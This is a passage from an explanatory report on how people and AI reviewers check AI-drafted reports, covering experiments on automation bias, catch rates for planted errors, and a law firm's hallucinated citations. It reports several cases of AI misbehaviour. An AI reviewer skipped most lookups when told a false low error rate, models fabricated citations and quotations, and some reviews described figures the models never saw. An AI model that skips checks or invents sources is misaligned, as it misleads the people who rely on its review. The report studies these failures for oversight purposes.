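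For each row, the checker opens the source, finds the right table, year and unit, and types in the value before looking at the draft's claim and comparing the two. A spreadsheet can hide the draft's values until the end. Working in this order helps avoid the mistake with Company A's nine-month sales, because someone who searches for "sales, third quarter" instead of "225" has to find the right column first.

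| Item | Source of record | Value in source | Value in draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size, 2025 | Statistical office, market table | 2.4 billion dollars | 4.2 billion dollars | Defect |
| Company A sales, third quarter | Quarterly report, income statement | 75 million dollars | 225 million dollars | Defect |
| Company A sales, 2025 | Annual accounts, income statement | 300 million dollars | 300 million dollars | Match |
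| Number of licensed firms | Regulator's register | Not found | 48 | Open |

Recording the source value also makes a skipped check easier to see. A checker can enter a tick without opening the document, but has to get a value from the document or somewhere else. If typing each value takes 15 seconds, the 30 copied figures in the market report need an extra seven and a half minutes. At 600 minutes per escaped defect, recording the values makes up for the extra time if it prevents one such defect in every 80 reports.

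The same order works for claims that aren't numbers. For a citation, the checker reads the cited passage and writes down in a few words what it establishes, such as "prices rose in Germany, 2023 only", before rereading the sentence that cites it. For a quotation, the checker pastes in the original words. When the checker can't find a source, they leave the row open instead of marking it "probably fine".

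A doctor answering a patient's message has no time for a spreadsheet, but can read the message and the chart before the draft and note the main concern. In Biro's experiment, a physician who had written "possible clot, see today" would have known what to look for in the reply. Writing the note takes a few seconds and helps catch the kind of error that comparing facts would miss.

The checker also sets the time in advance. At three minutes each, 30 figures need 90 minutes. Without a planned time, a checker who finds ten correct rows in a row may hurry through the next twenty, although those ten are little evidence that the eleventh is right. If the checker finishes in 40 minutes, somebody should ask how. If the deadline arrives first, the remaining rows stay marked as unchecked, so that whoever signs the report knows about them. A check that takes nearly ten hours also needs breaks, and it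 is sensible to start with the rows where an error would be most serious, while the checker is fresh.

The checker looks for omissions in a separate pass, using a separate list of the 15 required points. For each point, they record the page where it appears in the draft or write "absent". They finish both passes even if they find a defect early, since the draft may contain others.

### What happens when reviewers get help

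Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's has the best experimental support. Fogliato, Buçinca and their colleagues tested this with judgments about X-rays and food. Having people type in a source value first applies the same idea to a simpler task, but these experiments did not test whether it helps them catch wrong figures.

Putting the source beside the draft saves time, but it may not be enough. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues had the full source and still missed half of the omissions. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for a source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The same presumably applies to a draft in which the AI justifies its own figures.

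Highlighting doubtful passages has had mixed results. In 37 of their 75 reviews, chosen at random, Bedi and colleagues had software flag unsupported sentences in the summary and facts that might be missing from it. Coverage of omissions rose from 50.4 to 79 percent, counting everything that either the clinician or the software marked, and the reviews took no longer.

The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3 percent of the omissions with flags, not 79 percent, and 50.4 percent without flags. The study was so small that this gain could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the flags did not improve the edited summaries. By an automated count, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. The clinicians edited unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the software had flagged them.

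The flags may have failed to improve the edits because so many were false alarms. Reviews averaged about 25 omission flags, and only 17.7 percent of the flags pointed to a true omission, according to GPT-5's labels. One of the clinicians also rewrote most summaries from scratch, which left little use for flags. In separate tests with long documents, a later version of the software had to flag 62 to 72 percent of the source sentences to meet its target for omissions, so the reader might as well read the whole record.

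Flags might also draw attention away from unflagged material. The trial is somewhat reassuring, since the clinicians with flags still found 22.3 percent of the omissions beyond those the software had marked. But a short study of three co-authors doesn't show what staff would do after a year of mostly accurate flags. For the market report, it would be safer to check the flagged rows first and then the rest.

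Planted errors are another way to keep people alert. Airport screening systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which makes targets less rare and lets screeners learn what they missed. Wolfe's group found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep catching targets after they became rare again. Other remedies the group tried did not work.

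It is not yet known whether planting errors in AI drafts helps the people who check them. An office that tries it has to record every planted error and remove each one before delivery, or the exercise will itself leave errors in the delivered work. Looking for planted errors also takes some of the time available for finding real ones. Planted errors can also be used to measure how many defects a check finds.

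Training seems to help, although most of the evidence concerns years of professional experience rather than courses. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%. According to the study, this estimate needs confirmation in a larger group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI advice when they are also taught how AI works, but better diagnoses on average don't show that they catch more of the AI's mistakes.

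Practice on the task itself may be more useful than a general warning about AI. A new checker could review an old draft with known defects, then compare what they found with the full list. An hour of this would at least show whether the person reads column headings and looks up the cited passages.

### Weak reviewers and old models

Experience makes a large difference, so a firm can choose better checkers, but it can't assume that seniority makes them reliable. The senior radiologists in China caught far more errors than the residents. But the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Biro's results also came from practicing physicians, working on the kind of message they answer every week.

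Researchers chose the errors in most of these experiments, so the age of the models matters less than it may seem. An outdated vaccine recommendation is equally easy to overlook whichever model wrote it. But an old experiment can't show how often a current model makes errors, or which kinds it makes. More recent evidence points to the same weakness in people. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

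Better models could raise or lower the share of errors people catch. If a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, readers may become less suspicious, and the remaining mistakes may take more expertise to recognize. But a model that reliably cites the right page for each claim makes checking easier, so people may check more thoroughly.

A more accurate model can be safer overall even if checkers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older model made errors in 10 percent of drafts and checkers caught 80 percent of them, so 2 percent of drafts went out with an error. If a newer model makes errors in 1 percent of drafts and checkers catch only half of them, 0.5 percent go out with an error, a quarter of the old rate. A firm that expected this rate to fall tenfold, as the model's own error rate did, would predict 0.2 percent, less than half the actual figure.

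## Which checks software and AI reviewers can take over

An ordinary program can do some of the checks on the analyst's list better than a person, because it can easily compare two strings of text and is as accurate on the sixtieth row as on the first. An *AI reviewer*, a model that checks a draft, can attempt many of the others. It misses some errors and raises some false alarms, so the firm needs to know roughly how often it does each. The remaining checks need a professional's judgment.

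Most items need more than one of these:

| Item | A program can confirm | An AI reviewer can look for | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | The work exists and its details match | A passage that doesn't support the sentence | Whether the source is good enough for the claim |
| Quotations | The words match the original | The wrong speaker or a misleading context | Whether the cuts are fair |
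| Figures | Totals and percentages are correct | The wrong row, period or unit | Which definition of the market the client needs |
| Omissions | A required field isn't empty | A listed fact that is absent | What belongs on the list |
| Recommendation | Nothing useful | Contradictions and objections | Whether the evidence supports the advice |

An AI reviewer should replace a person's check only after someone has measured how often the AI catches the kind of error the check is meant to find. Until then, the person should still do the full check and treat the AI's flags as extra help.

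### Citations, quotations and totals

A citation checker extracts the title, authors and other details from each reference, searches databases for the work and compares those details with the record it finds. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares five such tools, which range from basic checks that a work exists to comparisons of authors and years across several databases. The analyst has to find out which details a tool compared before relying on a "verified" result.

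*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and AI models on references with 14 kinds of fault, such as an invented title or authors taken from another paper. The table applies its results to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, a share the paper describes as realistic for conference papers.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 20) | Sound references flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
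| Lookup of the DOI, a work's permanent identifier | 4 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without a database | 18 | 151 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 |
| bibtex-updater, the researchers' own program | 16 | 50 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 20 | 36 |

GPT-5.1 flagged nearly half of the sound references because it tended to treat a work's absence from any one database as a sign of fabrication, and every database has gaps. The combination in the last row does much better. The program decides the clear cases and passes only the rest to the model. Almost two-thirds of the combination's flags are still false alarms.

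That result is probably a best case, since Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. Also, most of the references were to machine-learning papers, which scholarly databases cover well. The market report cites company filings and regulators' notices, and the analyst would have to look up many of those by hand.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes another database-backed checker, which flagged 94 of 100 invented citations that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. It caught most of them because the listed authors didn't match any real paper with that title. The test included no genuine citations, so it doesn't measure how often the checker flags those by mistake.

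The program should compare each quotation with the original text, ignore line breaks and the style of quotation marks, and report every other difference. The analyst has to get the original from its publisher, because a copy supplied by an AI may be invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had written, and a program that compared the brief with those files could have reported a perfect match.

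Programs can also check whether the numbers in a set of accounts agree with each other. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) changed one number at a time in the financial statements of 43 large American companies. A program then checked the statements against 15 rules, such as that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms on the original statements but caught only 52.8 percent of the changes. It found every broken link between one statement and another but only 14.2 percent of the errors in comparisons between years, because few of the rules covered those comparisons.

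Adding more rules did not solve the problem. With 30 relationships, the program caught every change but also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the new rules required the visible lines to add up to the subtotal, but the extracted data often left lines out.

AI models also raised false alarms. In nine of 14 complete runs, they flagged 95 to 100 percent of the correct statements, possibly because the instructions listed simplified subtotals to check. One model raised no false alarms and caught every change in the first version of the test. Its catch rate fell to 79 percent when Panda rounded the altered numbers like the ones around them, so it had been catching some of the errors by their stray decimals.

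### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven systems, including two commercial review tools. The models found his first set of errors too easily, so he made a harder set, partly by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

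The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the weakest caught 30. Together the eleven systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

These catch rates came with many comments. GPT-5.5 made 512, or about 51 per paper, and all eleven systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, counting duplicates. Checking all 364 at one minute each would take a person about six hours. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and some of the extra comments may well be right, since the original papers had flaws of their own. He ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models probably catch more.

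*To Err Is Human* measures an AI checker's false alarms. The checker uses GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, then to examine each suspected mistake again and discard the doubtful ones. The researchers reviewed 316 flags and confirmed that 263 of them, or 83.2 percent, were real mistakes. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60 percent of them. It did best on formulas, at 66.7 percent, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8 percent.

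If both rates held for a report with ten errors, the checker would find six and raise about one false alarm. The false-alarm rate may not apply to such a report, because the study included only papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious.

Instructions also affect how many errors an AI reviewer catches. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two older open-weight models review them. With an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1 percent of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2 percent. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received.

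Results from old models are a poor guide to current ones. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review data that a researcher had copied from documents, and it caught 2 of 39 planted errors (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, 2025). That result and the 71 in 100 result come from tasks too different for the gap between them to measure progress, but a firm that tried an AI reviewer in 2024 and gave up should try again.

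### Why AI reviewers miss omissions, and what helps

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinic notes to test omissions separately from other errors. Each pair had a sound note and a copy with one error. In 298 copies the error was a missing fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it was a false or altered statement. The researchers gave AI reviewers the transcript and asked them to judge each note.

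Across eight simple designs, the reviewers rated the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 percent of the pairs with added or altered content. They did so in 50 to 63 percent of the pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50 percent. The model can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves it no statement to check.

A clinic has only one version of each note, which makes omissions harder to detect. The design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of sound notes, a difference too small to be much use. Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions, asking eight times and having software improve the prompt. These changes mostly made the reviewers flag more or fewer notes, without making them much better at distinguishing the two kinds.

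What restored part of the ability was to have the reviewer list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The researchers did this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the simple designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and look up in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and look up in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

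In the version with separate steps, a model lists the facts without seeing the note. Another step grades their importance, and a model then checks whether the note contains each fact. The program flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This costs about 45 cents per note, and the flag names the missing fact. The single prompt costs about 5 cents and catches more omissions, but its flag is only a score below 10, so the doctor has to find what is missing.

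About a third of the improvement came from giving the reviewer the list, and the rest from requiring a separate answer for each fact. Averaging those answers into one score loses most of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. In a smaller test, flagging a note for any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent of the notes with omissions, while using the average caught 7.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

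Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost always fail when the missing fact still appears under another heading in the note. Of 57 such notes, the version with separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Checking for listed facts also doesn't reveal invented ones, so the version with separate steps needs another reviewer to look for those.

The rates also changed a good deal when Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4 percent of those the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, since the audit used a strict standard. After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2 percent of the notes with a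 confirmed omission and 5.2 percent of the cleared notes. A clinic would have to reset the threshold for its own notes.

For the market report, an AI reviewer can look for each of the 15 required points on the analyst's list and quote the passage where it appears. This would save some of the 30 minutes set aside for this check. The analyst still needs the hour to write the list.

### What the AI reviewer should see

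An AI reviewer may do less checking if it is told the draft is reliable. Lijo tested this with short briefs, each giving nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a filing at a time. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as 600 minutes.

In the main comparison, 30 percent of the drafts had a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through in 40 briefs. When the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewer looked up far fewer figures on the same drafts, and none in 29 of the 40. It let a wrong figure through in nine briefs, or 22.5 percent.

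The reviewer's choice made sense given the false rate of 3 percent. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, while skipping the check would lose 18 minutes on average, based on a 3 percent chance of losing 600. At the true rate of 30 percent, the average loss is 180 minutes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief.

Adding a warning didn't solve the problem. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of them it noted that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then looked up nothing. When Lijo left out all information about the drafter, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. The experiment used only one reviewer model, with the costs spelled out, so other models may behave differently. The safest course is to leave out the error rate, require a lookup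 for every figure, and count the lookups in the software's log.

Earlier verdicts can also influence an AI reviewer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts. In some runs, the instructions included a randomly chosen low "prior score". Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average in those runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

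In a second test, on a company's classification data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48 percent of corrections and turned about 10 percent of correct judgments into errors. Telling the model to disregard the earlier result helped somewhat in the classification test but did not reduce the effect on scores, so it is safer to remove the earlier result.

The reviewer should also check each claim against the original document. If a scanned table shows 3.1 billion but the text-recognition software reads it as 8.1, a drafter and a reviewer that both work from the converted text will have the wrong number. The reviewer should search for the figure itself instead of relying on a passage the drafter copied out. For each item, it needs the claim and access to the source, but not the drafter's reasoning, the drafter's stated confidence or another reviewer's verdict.

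### Whether a different model helps

Two models can make the same mistake even if they never see each other's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

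Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers accept the same false claim. If the reviewers separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 percent of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, the study's average for pairs from the same model family, the overlap rises to 16.6 percent. With 0.26, its average for pairs from different families, the overlap is 14.5 percent. If the second reviewer is instead from the same family but accepts only 15 percent of false claims, the overlap is 10.4 percent. In this example, a more accurate second reviewer helps more than one from a different family.

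Pairing models from different families had a small and inconsistent effect on the share of false claims that both accepted. The share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one measuring method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. These figures come from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity while the models judged simple true-or-false claims, so they are only a rough guide to reviews of a report. A reviewer from a different family is still worth choosing if it is equally accurate and costs no more.

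This seems to conflict with Litvak's result, where combining systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, but the two tests combined answers differently. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it. In the Colombian test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A majority vote discards a correct warning that only a few models raise. Pooling the warnings keeps it, but also keeps every model's false alarms. A firm with several AI reviewers should pool their flags if it has time to examine them, and otherwise use the best single reviewer.

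### How much to leave to machines

People miss many errors even with the source open, which is one argument for using machines. Machines are also cheap. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents, so a firm can afford to review every draft. Without machine review, many clinic notes would probably never be compared with the recording.

One argument against handing checks to software and AI reviewers is that most of the catch rates come from planted errors, and Fox and colleagues' results changed sharply on real notes. False alarms can take up the time the tools were supposed to save. People may also check less carefully if they expect software to catch what they miss. Sometimes there are few errors to catch. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error. Having Sonnet review 20 of them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone,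 and neither approach let an error through.

Firms should let programs do the checks that are exact comparisons, but the savings are modest because these are mostly the quick checks. Suppose a citation checker matches 20 of the market report's 25 citations and the analyst spends two minutes on each of the other five. That saves 40 of the 50 minutes spent checking that the sources exist and are correctly identified. Matching the quotations automatically might save another 10 minutes, bringing the total to less than a tenth of the original 580.

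Checking that sources support the claims takes far longer, and none of these experiments measured what share of unsupported claims an AI reviewer catches in a business report. For now, an AI reviewer is best used in addition to the analyst's check. It can replace that check once it catches at least as many serious errors in the firm's own drafts as the analyst does, and clearing its false alarms takes less time than the analyst's check.

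### What to do with a flag or a clean result

A flag shows a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still needs to check the source before deleting anything. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a second check of 75 citations that the software had classed as invented found that eight were real.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a careful way to decide whether a flagged reference is invented. The researchers first searched using whatever the citation provided, such as a link, an identifier or page numbers, and then searched the web for the title. They classed the citation as invented only if they found no corresponding paper, or found a similar one with at least two important details that didn't match. The market report needs a stricter rule for what to correct, since a citation with one wrong detail is still defective even if the work is real.

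The analyst records whether each flag is a defect or a false alarm, and which source they used to decide. If the AI reviewer suggests a correction, the analyst checks that against the source too. The checker in *To Err Is Human* proposed a correct fix for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified, so a person still had to work out the answer for about a quarter of them.

A clean result from a program covers only the comparison the program made. If it matched a quotation word for word, the analyst doesn't need to compare the words again but still has to check the speaker and context. The software should also report "match" separately from "could not read the file", because a report that lists only problems makes an unread document look clean.

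A clean result from an AI reviewer is much weaker evidence. In Fox and colleagues' audit, 15.4 percent of notes had an omission. If the AI reviewer caught omissions and raised false alarms at the same rates on these notes as in the benchmark, 12.4 percent of the notes that passed the version with separate steps would still have an omission, as would 10.9 percent of those that passed the single-prompt version. A doctor who receives an unflagged note therefore has nearly as much reason to check that it records the patient's allergies as if no AI had reviewed it.

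## Assigning an owner to each check

When an AI reviewer flags a figure, someone still has to open the accounts and decide whether the figure is wrong, and someone has to check the figures the AI didn't flag. A firm can name an owner for each check in a few minutes, but that helps only if the owner is able to do the check.

The owner of a check needs access to the source of record and enough knowledge to judge it. An assistant who can't open the interview recording can only compare a quotation with another copy of it. Almost any careful person can see that 2.4 is not 4.2, but only someone who knows the industry can say whether a table measures the market the client asked about.

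The check needs time in the schedule, and its owner needs the authority to stop the work. Otherwise, a report may go out with an unresolved market-size estimate because the client is waiting.

Few people have all of this without help from the firm:

| Candidate | Access to sources | Knowledge | Time | Authority to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who prompted the model | Good, if they supplied the sources | Knows the request, may not know the subject | Often used up on the draft | Weak once a senior colleague wants the draft |
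| Second reader | Depends on what the drafter passes on | Has to learn the assignment | Fitted around other work | Usually none |
| Specialist checker | Good | Strong on sources, weaker on the client's needs | Yes, because checking is the job | Only if the firm grants it |
| Editor or supervisor | Possible, but seldom used | Strong on standards or on the subject | Minutes per page | Yes |
| Signer | Possible, but seldom used | Often the strongest | Least of all | Yes |
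| Tool's supplier | None to the client's private files | Doesn't know what the client asked | None for a single report | None |

The supplier can be responsible only for how the tool runs, such as keeping logs and announcing changes to the model. The signer is responsible for the finished report regardless, but rarely has the nearly ten hours it takes to compare it with its sources.

*Human-in-the-loop*, an opinion piece by the law firm Macfarlanes, compares AI to a junior team member whose work experienced lawyers must review at set checkpoints. This kind of review works well for judging an argument but less well for checking facts, because a supervisor could usually assume that a junior had opened the cases and can't assume the same of AI.

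### The person who used the model, or somebody else

Many firms give every check to whoever used the model. That person knows what they asked for, which files they attached and which answers they already rejected. According to AMWA Northern California, medical writers who draft a clinical study report themselves learn why certain numbers look the way they do, while the reviewer of an AI draft has to reconstruct those reasons. But someone who only prompted the model may not know them either, in which case their advantage is mostly that they know the request.

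Others, including AMWA Northern California, want different people to draft and check. By the time the person who prompted the model starts checking, they have read the draft several times, asked for changes and perhaps told a colleague it is nearly done, so they have reasons to want it to be right. The lawyer in the *Leiske* case corrected his own brief after a warning, then assured the court that the authorities supported it. AMWA Northern California's recommendation comes from a conference talk, without supporting measurements.

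The relevant experiments, done in hospitals and laboratories, test whether two people catch more errors than one. None compares the person who prompted a model with a fresh reader of the same draft.

### Why a second reader adds less than expected

Suppose two readers check a draft independently and each misses 30 percent of the defects. Together they miss 9 percent (30 percent of 30 percent). If the second reader relaxes because somebody has already checked the draft, and misses 65 percent of the remaining defects, 19.5 percent get through. The second reader then catches 10.5 of every 100 defects in the original draft instead of 21.

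The first reader may relax too, knowing that another check will follow. If the first reader misses 46 percent of the errors and the second misses 65 percent of those left, about 30 percent get through, the same as with one careful reader alone.

Two readers can also find the same defects hard to spot. Even if both tried their hardest, a correlation of 0.3 between the two readers' misses would raise the share of defects that get past both from 9 to 15.3 percent, by the formula given earlier for pairs of AI reviewers.

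Psychologists call the drop in effort on a shared task *social loafing*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, with 36 people running a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to verify 144 automatic readings by opening the raw data. People solely responsible for this task fully checked 112.3 readings on average, while those who believed they shared it with a crewmate checked 84.6. Pairs together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137.

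Expecting individual feedback can keep people careful when they share a check. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared a monitoring task and expected only a team result found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When people expected individual results, they did about as well as those working alone, and the pairs did better.

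Some pairs of checkers don't loaf. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a rare letter. People working alone found 39.8 percent of the targets. Pairs in which the second person couldn't see the first person's marks found 70.9 percent, slightly more than the approximately 64 percent expected from two people working independently.

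In a second experiment, the later inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspectors. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. After the marks stopped, the pairs still found about 67 percent of the targets, compared with 36 percent for people alone.

Cymek suggests that these people may have kept trying because they had only one task, while those in the simulated plant had three. An office near a deadline is probably more like the plant. She also describes an earlier study of document checking, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. A partner might therefore read work less carefully when it comes from the firm's most careful analyst.

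People may also put less effort into checking when a machine has gone first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Half worked after a robot that marked nearly all the defects but missed five. They found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of each board, so a log of where they looked would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, a log of opened sources can show that nobody did a check, but it can't show how closely the owner compared the numbers.

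### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines. The second check is *independent* if each nurse works out the right drug and dose separately, and *primed* if the first nurse tells or shows the second what to expect.

Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital, as reported in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Of these doses, 3,563 required a double check, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from Westbrook's research partnership, PCHSS. Nurses did an independent check for about 1 percent of them and a primed check for 92.5 percent. The primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. They took 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours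 per 1,000 doses, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*.

This was an observational study, so it can't rule out other differences between the doses. But researchers who watched nurses at work describe similar behavior in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*. They call the process behind the second signature "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole check when the dose had been right on Wednesday and hadn't changed.

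In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, and the nurses caught none of them. In 14 cases, they discussed the step that contained the error but didn't notice the mistake.

Trials give a somewhat better picture. The 2018 trial in AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses, although many still went undetected. A newer one, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, had 82 nurses give medicines in simulations with planted errors. It compared a single check with a fully independent double check:

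| Nurses | Single check: errors caught | Independent double check: errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If the two nurses had been fully independent and as careful as single checkers, they would have caught about 89 percent of the errors. They achieved only about half the expected improvement and took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines. The small fall among early-career nurses could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain. These nurses caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair.

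The evidence supports giving each check to one person, who knows that nobody else will do it. It is only suggestive on the disputed question of who that person should be. Fresh readers can add a lot, as the experienced nurses did, but they add little if they see the answer first or assume that somebody else has found the errors. The person who used the model knows the files, so they should correct the extracted figures before any prose is written. Somebody else should own the final check of anything the client might act on.

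A full second check of every item is harder to justify. Suppose the first reader catches 70 percent of wrong figures, and each one that reaches the client takes 590 minutes longer to fix than it would now. A second three-minute check with the same catch rate saves time only if more than about 2.4 percent of the figures in the original draft were wrong. If the second reader is less careful and catches only 35 percent, the threshold doubles to 4.8 percent. For most items, it is better for the two readers to divide the list. For the few that could change the client's decision, the second reader should work from a blank copy of the list, and both readers should later learn what they missed.

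### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, another firm in the case, checked the citations. They told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document*.

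Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April. The next day he phoned Boies Schiller to thank its lawyers and apologize. On Saturday he told the judge in a letter that some of the errors were AI hallucinations (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

The firm had rules against this. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every answer and citation independently. The firm also had a separate process for reviewing all citations, whether a person or AI had written them. Dietderich wrote that people working on the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review had then missed the AI errors and others that people seemed to have made.

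His letter corrects 42 paragraphs or notes. Half are in the motion, where the letter replaces one supposed quotation from *In re Soundview Elite* with a paraphrase and changes the citation's volume number, page and year. The other half are in five related documents, and the firm believes AI caused none of those errors. Most are small, such as wrong paragraph numbers and human rights reports cited under the wrong titles. If the firm put these documents through the same review, that review was also weak at catching ordinary mistakes.

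Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These...* (2026) describes the traditional check at such a firm. A junior lawyer prints the cases and compares them with the brief line by line, then a midlevel lawyer does the same. The article argues that people gradually edit a draft less heavily once AI has written part of it. That would fit the experiments on second readers, but Dietderich didn't explain who had reviewed the citations, how long they had or what they compared. The reviewers may have relaxed, run out of time or never opened the cases.

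Dietderich took responsibility for the failure. In his letter, he described duties that applied to every lawyer but named nobody who had to check each citation in this motion against its source. Boies Schiller's lawyers had the sources, the knowledge and a strong reason to look for errors. But they had no power to stop the filing, so they could only find the errors after the judge had received it.

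### When the owner has no time or power

Naming an owner can also let an organization choose in advance whom to blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's examples, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization that runs it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a control panel light had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

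An analyst is in a similar position when they have two hours to check 73 items and a partner has already promised delivery. If a wrong figure reaches the client, the firm can point to the analyst's name on the list.

Sanctions can fall on individuals in the same way. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the judge faulted the attorney for failing to verify a brief and decided not to penalize the firm. This appears to be the *Leiske* case. The attorney had ample opportunity to check the corrected brief, so he is a poor example of someone without power. But the fine gave the firm no direct reason to change how it staffs its checks.

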